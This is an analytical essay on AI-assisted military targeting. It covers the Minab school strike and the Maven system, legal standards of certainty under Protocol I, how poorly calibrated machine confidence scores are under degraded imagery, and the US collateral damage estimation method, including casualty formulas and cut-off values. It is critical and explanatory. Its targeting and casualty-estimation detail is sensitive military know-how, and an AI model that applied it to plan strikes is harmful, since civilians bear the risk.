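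None of this establishes that Maven picked the school. For decades, the United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site was not already on one. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, but it is unclear whether the school was among them.

In the clearest account of Maven's part, Erfan reports that some Central Command staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab entry. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right about its responsibilities, some of its users were counting on a check that the company did not think it had to provide.

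### Whether AI made the error worse

Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor much the same, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Crootof also resists blaming the software, but she faults the Pentagon as an institution. She argues that it used a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and had scrapped the practices that might have corrected it.

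Woodcock and Dorsey think that asking whether AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow. They argue that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed and scale, and removed the delays in which people might have questioned it. Just Security raises a related possibility, that Maven "laundered" the old label by making it look as if it had been analyzed.

There is strong evidence that the mistake originated in human error. The label described the site as it had been about a decade earlier, and although someone spotted the problem, others failed to pass it on or act on it. The same kind of mistake happened in Belgrade without any AI.

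Woodcock and Dorsey's argument is about what happened after the label was already wrong, and there is less evidence for it. Erfan reports that Maven helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, which fits their account. Commanders could have bypassed the database warnings with or without Maven. But if staff could not have prepared so many targets for the first day by hand, then without Maven they might have left out a low-priority building beside a naval base, or reached it later with a newer image. To test that, investigators would need to know when the school entered the strike plan and who opened its file, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

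Former officials quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) said that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. This is compatible with both accounts, because software can work as designed and still move a bad record towards a strike before anyone checks it.

### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also uses more open-source information and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before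 anyone authorises a strike.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a bad entry, an analyst has to fix the record. Otherwise, the next planner who opens it may find the old label. The published descriptions don't report how many bad entries the new checks catch or how many false alerts they produce.

### Whether change detection could have caught the error

Change detection software aligns two images of the same place from different dates and marks the differences. There were many such differences at Minab. In an image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a sports field 20 metres long spans about 67 pixels, and a new wall around a building is visible even if only a pixel or two thick. Comparing an image from 2013 with one from 2018 would very probably have produced an alert.

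Image comparison can miss this kind of error, however, if both images were taken after the site's use changed. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The playground was already there by then. Software comparing that image with one from December 2025 might have found little change, because the site was a school in both. To catch the error, it would have had to compare the new image with one from when the site was a base, or check whether the building matched its label. A current vision-language model could attempt that check, although a sports field would not rule out a barracks.

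The image's reported date, December 2025, suggests that a newer image alone might not have been enough. That image would have met the 90-day limit for collateral damage analysis, and the planners may already have had a picture of a school in the file. Somebody still had to examine the target itself and question whether its label was correct.

False alerts would also be a problem if the software monitored the whole database. Suppose the database holds 100,000 entries, of which 100 have become civilian since their last review. Software that flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest would produce about 5,085 alerts, only 90 of them for sites that have become civilian. At half an hour per alert, one analyst would need more than a year to clear them. If the military ran the same check only on 1,000 nominated targets, it would get about 50 alerts, which ten analysts could clear in a morning. Checking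 targets at nomination is therefore much more practical than monitoring the whole database, as long as planners nominate them early enough for analysts to review the alerts.

Better perception would have addressed only part of the failure at Minab. A person had already detected the change in 2019, and the databases had flagged their information as old, which requires only a date and no imagery. Another alert would have helped if it had been specific ("this building appears to be a school") and if the system had withheld the target until someone responded. A commander who can dismiss a general warning to save time can also dismiss a more accurate one, though that would be harder to justify.

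A simpler check, without image analysis, might have worked as well for a school with its own website. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This check would be less useful for a school that isn't on any map, and it would not detect families who move into an empty barracks during a war. The barracks may look the same from above as it did when soldiers lived there.

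## How certain an attacker must be, and how well machines report their certainty

Before bombing an old barracks, an attacker may be unable to find out whether soldiers or displaced families are living in it. Protocol I's presumption of civilian status applies "in case of doubt". Attackers almost always have some doubt, so the protection the presumption gives depends on how much doubt is needed to trigger it.

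### How states read the doubt rule

The diplomats who negotiated Protocol I did not settle how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, recount that the conference considered two amendments and adopted neither. An Australian amendment would have kept the presumption of civilian status until someone's status was "otherwise established", and a Belgian and British amendment until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

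Some states that joined the Protocol read the rule narrowly. The British military manual applies it only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and adds that it does not override the duty to protect one's own troops. France made a similar reservation about protecting its troops. Norway's manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) by the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts. The ICRC's 2009 guidance also ties the standard to circumstances, calling for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do to troops or protected people.

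The United States, which is not a party, used to reject the presumption. Its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained one, arguing that a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty and encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The manual still ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to a footnote, this should not be read as creating courtroom rules of evidence.

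Nasu and Watts object that the revision goes further than Protocol I, whose rule applies only when mixed signs create doubt. The new American presumption applies from the start, to everyone and everything. Nasu and Watts also consider it unsettled whether customary law requires any such presumption. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) calls the changes significant but confusing to implement. One reason for confusion is that the new text requires commanders to start from the presumption but doesn't specify how strong the information must be to overcome it.

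It is also unclear how strictly the US military now applies the text. Human Rights Watch argues that the Pentagon has undermined legal oversight since 2025, partly by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

American troops are more likely to know the phrase "positive identification", which their rules of engagement define as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating it as the legal threshold. The word "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty that the law does not set, and commanders sometimes use the term to impose policies stricter than the law.

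### Weighing the two possible mistakes

Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, think the required certainty should vary with the stakes, so that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. In their formula, an attack is justified if the value of its desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it.

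They then break up the two probabilities. To achieve the effect, the attacker must have identified the target correctly, the strike must kill or damage it, and the loss must actually hurt the enemy. The unintended harm happens if the attacker has misidentified the target and the strike succeeds. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *k* the probability that the strike works, *n* the strength of the link between the loss and the desired effect, *M* the cost of sparing a combatant and *H* the cost of killing a civilian. The condition becomes:

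*p* × *k* × *n* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *k* × *H*

If a strike is equally likely to kill a combatant or a civilian, *k* cancels. If killing the combatant is certain to bring the desired effect, *n* is 1. What remains is a standard rule from decision theory, which is to attack only if:

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *M*)

| Cost of killing a civilian | Certainty required |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the cost of sparing a combatant | 0.2 |
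| Equal to it | 0.5 |
| Nine times as high | 0.9 |
| Ninety-nine times as high | 0.99 |

If wrongly attacking is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, an attacker who is 90% sure that a target is lawful faces the same expected loss either way. Attacking has a 10% chance of a loss of 9, and holding fire has a 90% chance of a loss of 1.

The simplified rule can set the threshold too low. Suppose the two costs are equal, but the enemy would probably replace a dead commander within days, so *n* is only 0.5. The required certainty then rises from 0.5 to 0.67. It also rises if the weapon would probably fail against the bunker the attacker believes is there, but would certainly destroy the house that might be there instead.

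### Haque's minimum

In the table's first row, the rule permits an attack on someone who is almost four times as likely to be a civilian as a combatant. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Adil Haque rejected what he called the Balancing Approach because of results like this. Schmitt and Schauss wrote down their version of the approach years later.

Haque sets a minimum standard that no military gain can lower. Soldiers may not intentionally kill someone they believe is a civilian, or someone they do not reasonably believe is a combatant. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise the test, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and must be substantial enough to justify forming a belief. A high probability alone would not always meet this test. For example, if nine in ten men in a district are fighters, each has a 90% chance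 of being one before anyone has observed him.

Haque's standard rises above its minimum as the danger falls. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they seem about to attack a much larger number of people, the soldier needs only a reasonable belief to shoot. If they threaten about three people, the soldier needs more confidence, and if they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be convinced. For planned killings of people who pose no immediate threat, Haque requires conclusive reason, except in rare cases. Soldiers who cannot reach the required certainty must hold their fire, and they may have to accept some risk to themselves to reach it.

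His reason is that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one, so *H* is higher than *M* even when one life is at stake on each side.

Both sides want more certainty when less is at stake, and both rule out attacks based on speculation. They disagree about valuable targets. If a man has a 40% chance of being an important commander, and the attacker gives the commander's death four times the weight of a civilian's, the inequality favours an attack but Haque forbids it. Schmitt and Schauss reply that their approach is closer to existing law and to what states have said, while Haque brings in ideas from outside the law. They are probably right about state practice in general, since the Norwegian and British manuals both allow for military considerations. But a 60% chance that someone is a civilian looks like substantial doubt even by the British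 standard, so thresholds below one half are hard to reconcile with Article 50.

Other scholars have proposed standards in between. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, a minimum probability of roughly 0.5. It also rejects raising the standard further to reflect the difference between killing and letting die, because that would count the same consideration twice. Geoffrey Corn, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, borrows a graduated set of standards from American search-and-seizure law. In his scheme, reasonable suspicion is enough for enemy soldiers and equipment, while an unconventional target far from active fighting requires something like clear and convincing proof.

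### Problems with a numerical threshold

No treaty or manual discussed here gives a value for *p*, *H* or *M*. Schmitt and Schauss say that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, and they offer their formulas only as an aid to thinking. A programmer who puts 0.9 into a weapon is therefore making a policy choice that the law does not settle.

People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and the certainty required depends heavily on that judgment. A commander who thinks a civilian death is as bad as a missed fighter needs 50% certainty, and one who thinks it nine times as bad needs 90%. The attacker also estimates *M*, and has an incentive to estimate it high.

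A threshold for each strike also permits many deaths over a long campaign. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, according to a White House count that Klare cites. If they had been 90% certain that each target was lawful, and that certainty was well calibrated, about 1,300 of the targets would have been unlawful. At 99% certainty, the figure would be about 130. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because real campaigns include many targets that are close to certain, such as known airfields.

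A defender of the rule can answer that if *H* and *M* are right for one strike, the gains also outweigh the losses over 13,000 strikes. This argument holds if the losses simply add up. It is weaker if a long series of mistakes turns a population against the attacker, or if the probabilities are wrong in the same direction. For example, one mislabelled set of training images can make a system overconfident about hundreds of targets.

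### What a confidence score means

To use any such rule, a machine has to supply *p*. Recognition software supplies a confidence score, which matches *p* only if the software is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the usual definition of calibration for detectors, under which, for example, about 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct.

Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Suppose 300 predictions have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of them are correct, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.9 and only 70% are correct. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, and the calibration error is 0.05. This average is small even though the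 software is badly overconfident in the 0.9 bin, from which an attacker would pick targets.

Many networks turn their scores into what look like probabilities by exponentiating the score for each label and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, a step called softmax. The results are positive and add up to one, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that nothing in the procedure guarantees that they are calibrated. They add up to one even if the image shows something that fits none of the network's labels.

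Developers can correct the scores after training. In temperature scaling, a common method, they divide the network's raw outputs by a single number before the softmax step. They choose that number using labelled images held back from training. The correction is fitted to those images, so when distribution shift changes the images the network receives, it may make more mistakes without its corrected scores falling.

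Even a perfectly calibrated score applies only to the label the developers tested. A calibrated score of 0.95 for "rifle" means a 95% chance that the object is a rifle, not a 95% chance that the person holding it is a lawful target. A score that was calibrated where fighters were common will also be too high where they are rare.

### The Air Force test of 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an early military example of overconfidence. An experimental US Air Force program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%, according to Major General Daniel Simpson.

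Simpson's account is five years old and omits the number of images and how his staff measured confidence, so it is weak evidence of how accurate current software is. But an attacker who required 50% certainty and trusted the program's reported confidence would have accepted most of its output, three quarters of which was wrong.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The same pattern appears in newer and much larger tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-recognition models on four collections of satellite and aerial scenes. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

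The models averaged 84% accuracy on clean images, with a calibration error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and to 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image. No classifier could be expected to see through complete cover, so the more worrying result is that the models' confidence did not fall far enough to match. At the fifth level, calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because the models were too confident. Sensor noise did more damage than cloud, and blur did less.

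Results on clean images poorly predicted which model would be best calibrated under cloud. Models trained on satellite and aerial imagery became more overconfident than models trained on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling did not help. For the models trained on overhead imagery, the calibration error at the third level of cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A different kind of classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

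Lehmann and colleagues used synthetic clouds and general scenes, and they did not retrain the underlying models. Retraining might have changed the results. Still, a military that chose software by how well calibrated it was in good weather would learn little about its calibration in bad weather.

Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct detection. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied people in infrared drone images, where a person fills less than 0.1% of the picture. A standard training method for improving calibration raised calibration error slightly, from 0.065–0.069 to 0.068–0.076. The method counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the reference box by at least half. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 tall, a box that is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically overlaps by only 30%, so the training lowered the detector's confidence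 in detections that were nearly on target. Scoring boxes by distance instead reduced the problem. The test images were like those used in training, and the test covered only whether a person was present.

Vision-language models can put their confidence into words, but two studies found them overconfident. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 2,000 questions about ordinary images with an average confidence of 0.999 but was right 55.6% of the time. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found overconfidence in three families of models answering questions about medical images. Larger models and different prompts did not remove it, although a simple statistical correction reduced it.

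Stated confidence can also have a low calibration error and still be of little use. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a model that was right about 90% of the time stated a confidence of about 0.9 for nearly every answer, so its calibration error was only 0.011. But a correct answer had a 56% chance of getting a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. A confidence signal taken from inside the same model reached 95% on the same measure.

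Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence may not connect that confidence to the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's written account of what it saw and how it reasoned. The model's stated confidence in what it saw barely changed in about 64–73% of cases before calibration training and 70–79% after. All these vision-language results come from fairly small open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

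Some newer methods partly correct the confidence that machines report. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the confidence of detectors for self-driving cars according to how common similar objects had been in training. Their method beat the standard corrections in both familiar and changed conditions. However, more reliable confidence estimates do not restore lost accuracy. In a test on foggy streets described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still located objects less well.

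### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels. For the truck under the tarpaulin, the set might contain only "rocket launcher", or both "rocket launcher" and "lorry carrying pipes". Including a civilian label in the set is a fairly natural way to represent doubt.

In the most common version, developers take, say, 999 labelled images that the network did not see in training. For each one, they calculate a score for how badly the correct label fits the network's output. They use the 950th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. The correct label will be in the set at least 95% of the time on average, however good or bad the network is, but a bad network produces larger sets.

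Average coverage can be high even when coverage for civilian vehicles is low. Suppose 90% of the vehicles are military and 10% are civilian. If the prediction sets contain the correct label for 99% of the military vehicles but only 59% of the civilian ones, overall coverage is still 95%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that the standard guarantee does not hold for individual classes, so coverage can fail when the mix of classes changes. Developers can set a separate cutoff for civilian vehicles, but then they need enough images of civilian vehicles from the area where the system will be used.

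The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of this assumption as "all too common" in ordinary use. The assumption also fails in war, where armies deliberately hide their vehicles or make them look civilian, streets turn to rubble, and families flee a district and leave mostly fighters behind. If the new images are harder than the old ones, coverage falls below 95% and the software gives no warning. Some versions of the method tolerate particular kinds of change, but developers have to anticipate or estimate them.

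### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to have software flag images unlike those it was trained on. Developers calculate an unfamiliarity score for each image and usually set the cutoff so that 95% of familiar images pass. This sets the false alarm rate on familiar images at 5%, but does not guarantee any limit on how many unfamiliar images pass.

Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar objects often miss many of them. *TriScore* (2026) tested several detectors on four benchmarks of small everyday images and handwritten digits, leaving some classes out of training. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the better detectors also accepted about half of the images from the missing classes. They did well on digits and much worse on photographs.

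Unfamiliar objects are hardest to detect when they resemble familiar ones, as *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) acknowledges. These are the dangerous cases in targeting, because software may mistake an armoured ambulance for a familiar troop carrier, whereas a farm sprayer that looks nothing like a military vehicle is unlikely to be attacked as one. When software does flag an object as unfamiliar, its other scores for that object deserve less trust, but the flag does not establish that the object is civilian.

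### Abstaining in case of doubt

A machine can follow a simple version of the doubt rule by abstaining from classifying a target when its confidence is too low. In an autonomous weapon, abstaining would mean holding fire, which treats the person as a civilian. In a decision-support system, it would mean passing the case to an analyst, who might still recommend a strike.

Being able to ask an analyst raises the certainty needed to attack. Suppose killing a civilian counts as a loss of 9, sparing a combatant as a loss of 1, and asking an analyst who is always right as a loss of 0.2 in time and effort. If *p* is the probability that the target is a combatant, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to hold fire when *p* is below 0.2, attack when it is above about 0.98, and ask in between. Without the analyst, the threshold for attack is 0.9. If the loss from asking rises to 0.5 because the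 target may drive away, the policy is to ask only when *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.94.

All of this relies on the machine's confidence falling when its predictions become less reliable. In Lehmann and colleagues' test, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images but not on severely corrupted ones. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar weakness in video, where a model's confidence fell too little as the evidence got worse.

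When confidence does fall, abstaining can leave many images unanswered. *Bigger or Cheaper?* set a confidence threshold at which each of two vision-language models answered 90% of clean images, then kept that threshold for dark images and images with glare.

| Model and condition | Images answered | Answers correct | Wrong answers among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
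| Smaller model, low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| Smaller model, glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| Larger model, clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Larger model, low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| Larger model, glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

The larger model followed the doubt rule, but doing so meant it answered fewer than half the images in poor conditions. The smaller model answered more of them and made more mistakes.

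People can also make a system abstain, whatever its confidence, when the weather, sensor or viewing angle falls outside the conditions in which they tested it. Such a rule would have stopped the Air Force program as soon as it received images from almost directly overhead. It would not detect that an enemy had repainted his lorries, and it would keep the software idle in many places where an army wants to use it.

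The law allows a system to abstain often, but commanders may not accept this. An air-defence gun that holds fire in haze may let a missile hit the ship, and an enemy who learns that smoke makes a weapon abstain will use smoke. When a decision-support system abstains, the staff must do the work. If the larger model's results carried over to targeting, analysts would have to examine 56% of cases in glare, compared with 10% in clear conditions. A headquarters that bought the software to make up for a shortage of analysts would then have a strong incentive to lower the threshold.

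## How harm to civilians is estimated before a strike

An attacker who is certain that the truck under the tarpaulin is a rocket launcher still has to estimate who else a strike would hurt. The US military's procedure for this is called collateral damage estimation. The most detailed public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies across the US armed forces. Some details may have changed since then, because a later version is classified, according to Defense Daily.

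### Five questions and five levels

Before engaging a target, staff have to answer five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
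5. Would the harm be excessive for the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The analyst who makes the estimate finds out who and what the strike could harm, looks for ways to reduce that harm, and estimates the casualties that would remain. The analyst also confirms that someone else has identified the target. The commander judges whether the harm would be excessive.

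Analysts first look for no-strike entities, which are places the military has recorded as civilian or specially protected. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, a 2009 Joint Staff slide deck, divides them into two categories. Category 1 covers hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Category 2 covers homes, hotels, markets, public utilities and any facility whose function is unknown. Treating facilities of unknown function as civilian resembles the presumption in Article 52(3).

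The collateral effects radius is the distance from an explosion within which the risk to civilians exceeds a set limit. In the early levels of the analysis, that limit is a 10% chance of a serious wound to someone standing unprotected on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. The collateral hazard area is the ground within that radius of the aimpoint or the target's edge.

The radius also allows for weapons that miss. Analysts combine the distance between the weapon's aimpoint and where it lands (*d*) with the distance between the target's recorded and true locations (*t*). For each, they use the distance that 90% of cases stay within. The total is √(*d*² + *t*²), so errors of 6 and 8 metres give a total of 10 metres.

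Analysts work through up to five levels and stop at the first that gives a low estimate.

| Level | What analysts examine | What a low estimate permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Whether anything civilian lies within the radius for any conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis of guided weapons | The same check with the largest radius for guided weapons | Guided weapons only |
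| 3. Choice of weapon | The radius for a particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4. Refined analysis | Blast damage to nearby buildings, according to how they are built | Usually only a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The number of civilian casualties | An attack whose estimate is within the commander's limit |

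Moving up a level usually shrinks the hazard area but restricts the attacker more, which can make the mission less likely to succeed or put the attacker's own troops in more danger. Measures that reduce one hazard can also increase another. A bomb that bursts in the air does less blast damage to buildings but throws more fragments at people in the open. A bomb that explodes underground traps most of its fragments but throws up earth and debris. Analysts can also recommend moving the aimpoint or changing the direction of attack. David Deptula, a retired US general, told Defense Daily that he had his aircraft drop 500-pound concrete bombs with no explosive on Iraqi missile systems parked beside mosques.

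Some targets go to level 5 regardless of the results at earlier levels. These include dual-use facilities, which serve both military and civilian purposes, such as a power station that supplies both a military base and a town. Analysts count everyone inside the affected part of such a facility as a civilian casualty unless they have more specific intelligence.

### From floor space to casualties

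Casualty analysis relies on a population density table, which gives the expected number of people per 1,000 square feet in each type of building. It has separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious festivals. Each regional command is responsible for its own tables, because people in different countries keep different hours and live in homes of different sizes. For each building in the hazard area, analysts calculate:

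casualties = (affected floor space ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor for a building is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the hazard area and 0.25 if it touches only the outer half. For civilians in an outdoor place such as a market, the factor is 1.

Suppose the block beside the truck measures 50 by 40 feet. Its six floors have 12,000 square feet of space, and a quarter of that, 3,000 square feet, lies within the radius. If the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and the factor is 1, the estimate is 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 casualties, dead or injured. Small changes in the inputs alter the result considerably:

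| Situation | Estimated casualties |
|---|---|
| Night, as above | 12 |
| Day, with two people per 1,000 square feet | 6 |
| Night, with a smaller warhead that reaches 10% of the floor space | 5 (4.8, rounded up) |
| Night, with the same floor space affected but only in the outer half of the hazard area | 3 |
| Night, with twice as many people as the table assumes | 24 |

An analyst can measure the block from a photograph and look up the radius of the warhead's effects. Unless someone has watched the building, the number of people inside is a guess based on how people in that region usually live. A casualty factor of 1 is cautious because it counts everyone estimated to be in the affected space as a casualty, but it does not correct for families missing from the population table.

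### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders not to mistake the estimates for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They list several things the method does not account for:

- People and cars passing by, if staff cannot predict their presence with reasonable certainty.
- Secondary explosions, for example of stored ammunition or fuel, because nobody can predict them consistently.
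- Weapons that malfunction, unknown delivery errors and changes of tactics by the crew.
- Differences in terrain. The standard figures mostly assume rolling ground and soft soil, and a blast on flat open ground can be dangerous at a much greater distance.

The first two omissions could matter a great deal for the truck, because the estimate of 12 excludes passers-by and any harm from rockets exploding under the tarpaulin.

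The instruction also lets staff skip the estimate for tank cannon and for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, the kind the gunship at Kunduz carried, but the duties of distinction and proportionality still apply. When time is short, an observer or aircrew can make a "field" estimate, often a spoken one. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded form of the method and say it creates more risk.

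The most serious omission is the possibility that the target has been misidentified. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, but the estimate begins after someone has identified it. Unless the target is dual-use, the calculation counts the people around it but not those inside. At Minab, the database listed the school as military, so an analyst who followed this procedure could have accurately predicted the damage to neighbouring buildings without counting any pupils.

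### The non-combatant casualty cut-off value

For years, US forces used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value to determine when commanders had to refer a decision upwards. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* explains it as the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without approval from senior leaders. Under the 2015 instruction, if the estimate was above the value, the decision went to the defence secretary or the president unless they had delegated it. With a cut-off of 10, staff could approve the strike on the truck by day, when the estimate is 6, but not at night, when it is 12.

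The cut-off was a policy on who decides whether to strike, so a strike below it could still be disproportionate and one above it could still be lawful.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who worked on early armed drone missions, told Defense Daily how the US military came to set a limit on expected civilian casualties. On 7 October 2001, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer blocked the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. Gersten says they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance, partly so that lawyers could not reopen the question during an operation. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and for much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets.

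The limits on civilian casualties loosened during the war against Islamic State. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) links the change to a new strategy of retaking cities and hunting the group's leaders. Senior officers could also make exceptions quickly. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and said Austin always left the decision to him.

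The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman said it had been neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch regretted the loss, because commanders had to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable when setting the number. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less harm. That is plausible, but commanders may also set low values where the fighting is less intense, so the pattern does not prove that the lower values reduced harm. Deptula, by contrast, argued that the zero limit went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

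Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, thought the cut-off served little purpose as long as nobody could trust the estimates. A limit of ten does not stop a strike that staff expect to hurt nobody but that kills a hundred people.

### How France does it

French doctrine uses the same five levels. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by the French armed forces' doctrine centre (CICDE), describes it as fully interoperable with the American and NATO method. The second French level still compares a weapon's precision with the size of the target, as the second American level did in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). The Americans removed their minimum-size test in 2015.

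France explains its risk limits differently. Its defence staff choose an acceptable probability of harm for each theatre of war, such as 0.1%, 1% or 10%. That limit stays constant through the first four levels, and analysts restrict the weapon further at each level to stay within it. At the fifth level, the limit no longer applies, and whoever approves the strike must accept that it will harm civilians. Stating the probability openly makes the policy choice easier to see. A 10% limit exposes civilians at the edge of the hazard area to a hundred times the risk of a 0.1% limit.

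### How accurate the estimates are

The parts of the method that deal with weapons have an empirical basis. The Joint Chiefs say the technical data come from weapon tests, combat observations and physics models. But there is only poor public evidence on whether the whole method, from floor plan to casualty count, predicts what happens to people.

*Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers*, a 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis, found that the formal process had never been "calibrated with real world data", as Defense Daily reported in January 2021. In 2010, a study for the Joint Staff had already called for checking the process against such data. The 2018 study proposed comparing past estimates with outcomes and correcting the model. Staff would then expect more harm where the model had underestimated it, and commanders could carry out strikes they had been rejecting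 only because the estimates were too high.

The Pentagon replied that it routinely updates the method, but that too many factors affect civilian casualties for it to isolate the contribution of one tool. This is a reasonable objection to crediting a particular program with saving lives, but a weaker one to calibration, which only requires comparing the number of people staff expected to be hurt with the number who were. Lewis told Defense Daily that such statistics were both practical and necessary, because analysts could already see differences between the two. He had noticed a pattern of strikes on buildings causing casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving them.

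Old population data are one possible cause. Garlasco said that when he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, his team used historical census figures, which biased the models from the start.

The most favourable figures are in *Targeted Killing and Accountability*, by the law professor Gregory McNeal (2014), who reported that fewer than 1% of pre-planned US operations that followed the method had caused collateral damage. Of the cases in which civilians were harmed, 70% involved failed identification, 22% weapon malfunction and only 8% harm that commanders had expected and accepted. The figures are based on the military's own data, so they omit any harm its investigators missed. The share for malfunctions is also hard to reconcile with Lewis's finding that malfunctions are much rarer than misidentification or incidental harm, though Lewis studied many kinds of incident, not just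 planned strikes.

If McNeal's figures are right, the blast model could still be good, but 92% of the cases where civilians were hurt had a cause that the estimate does not cover.

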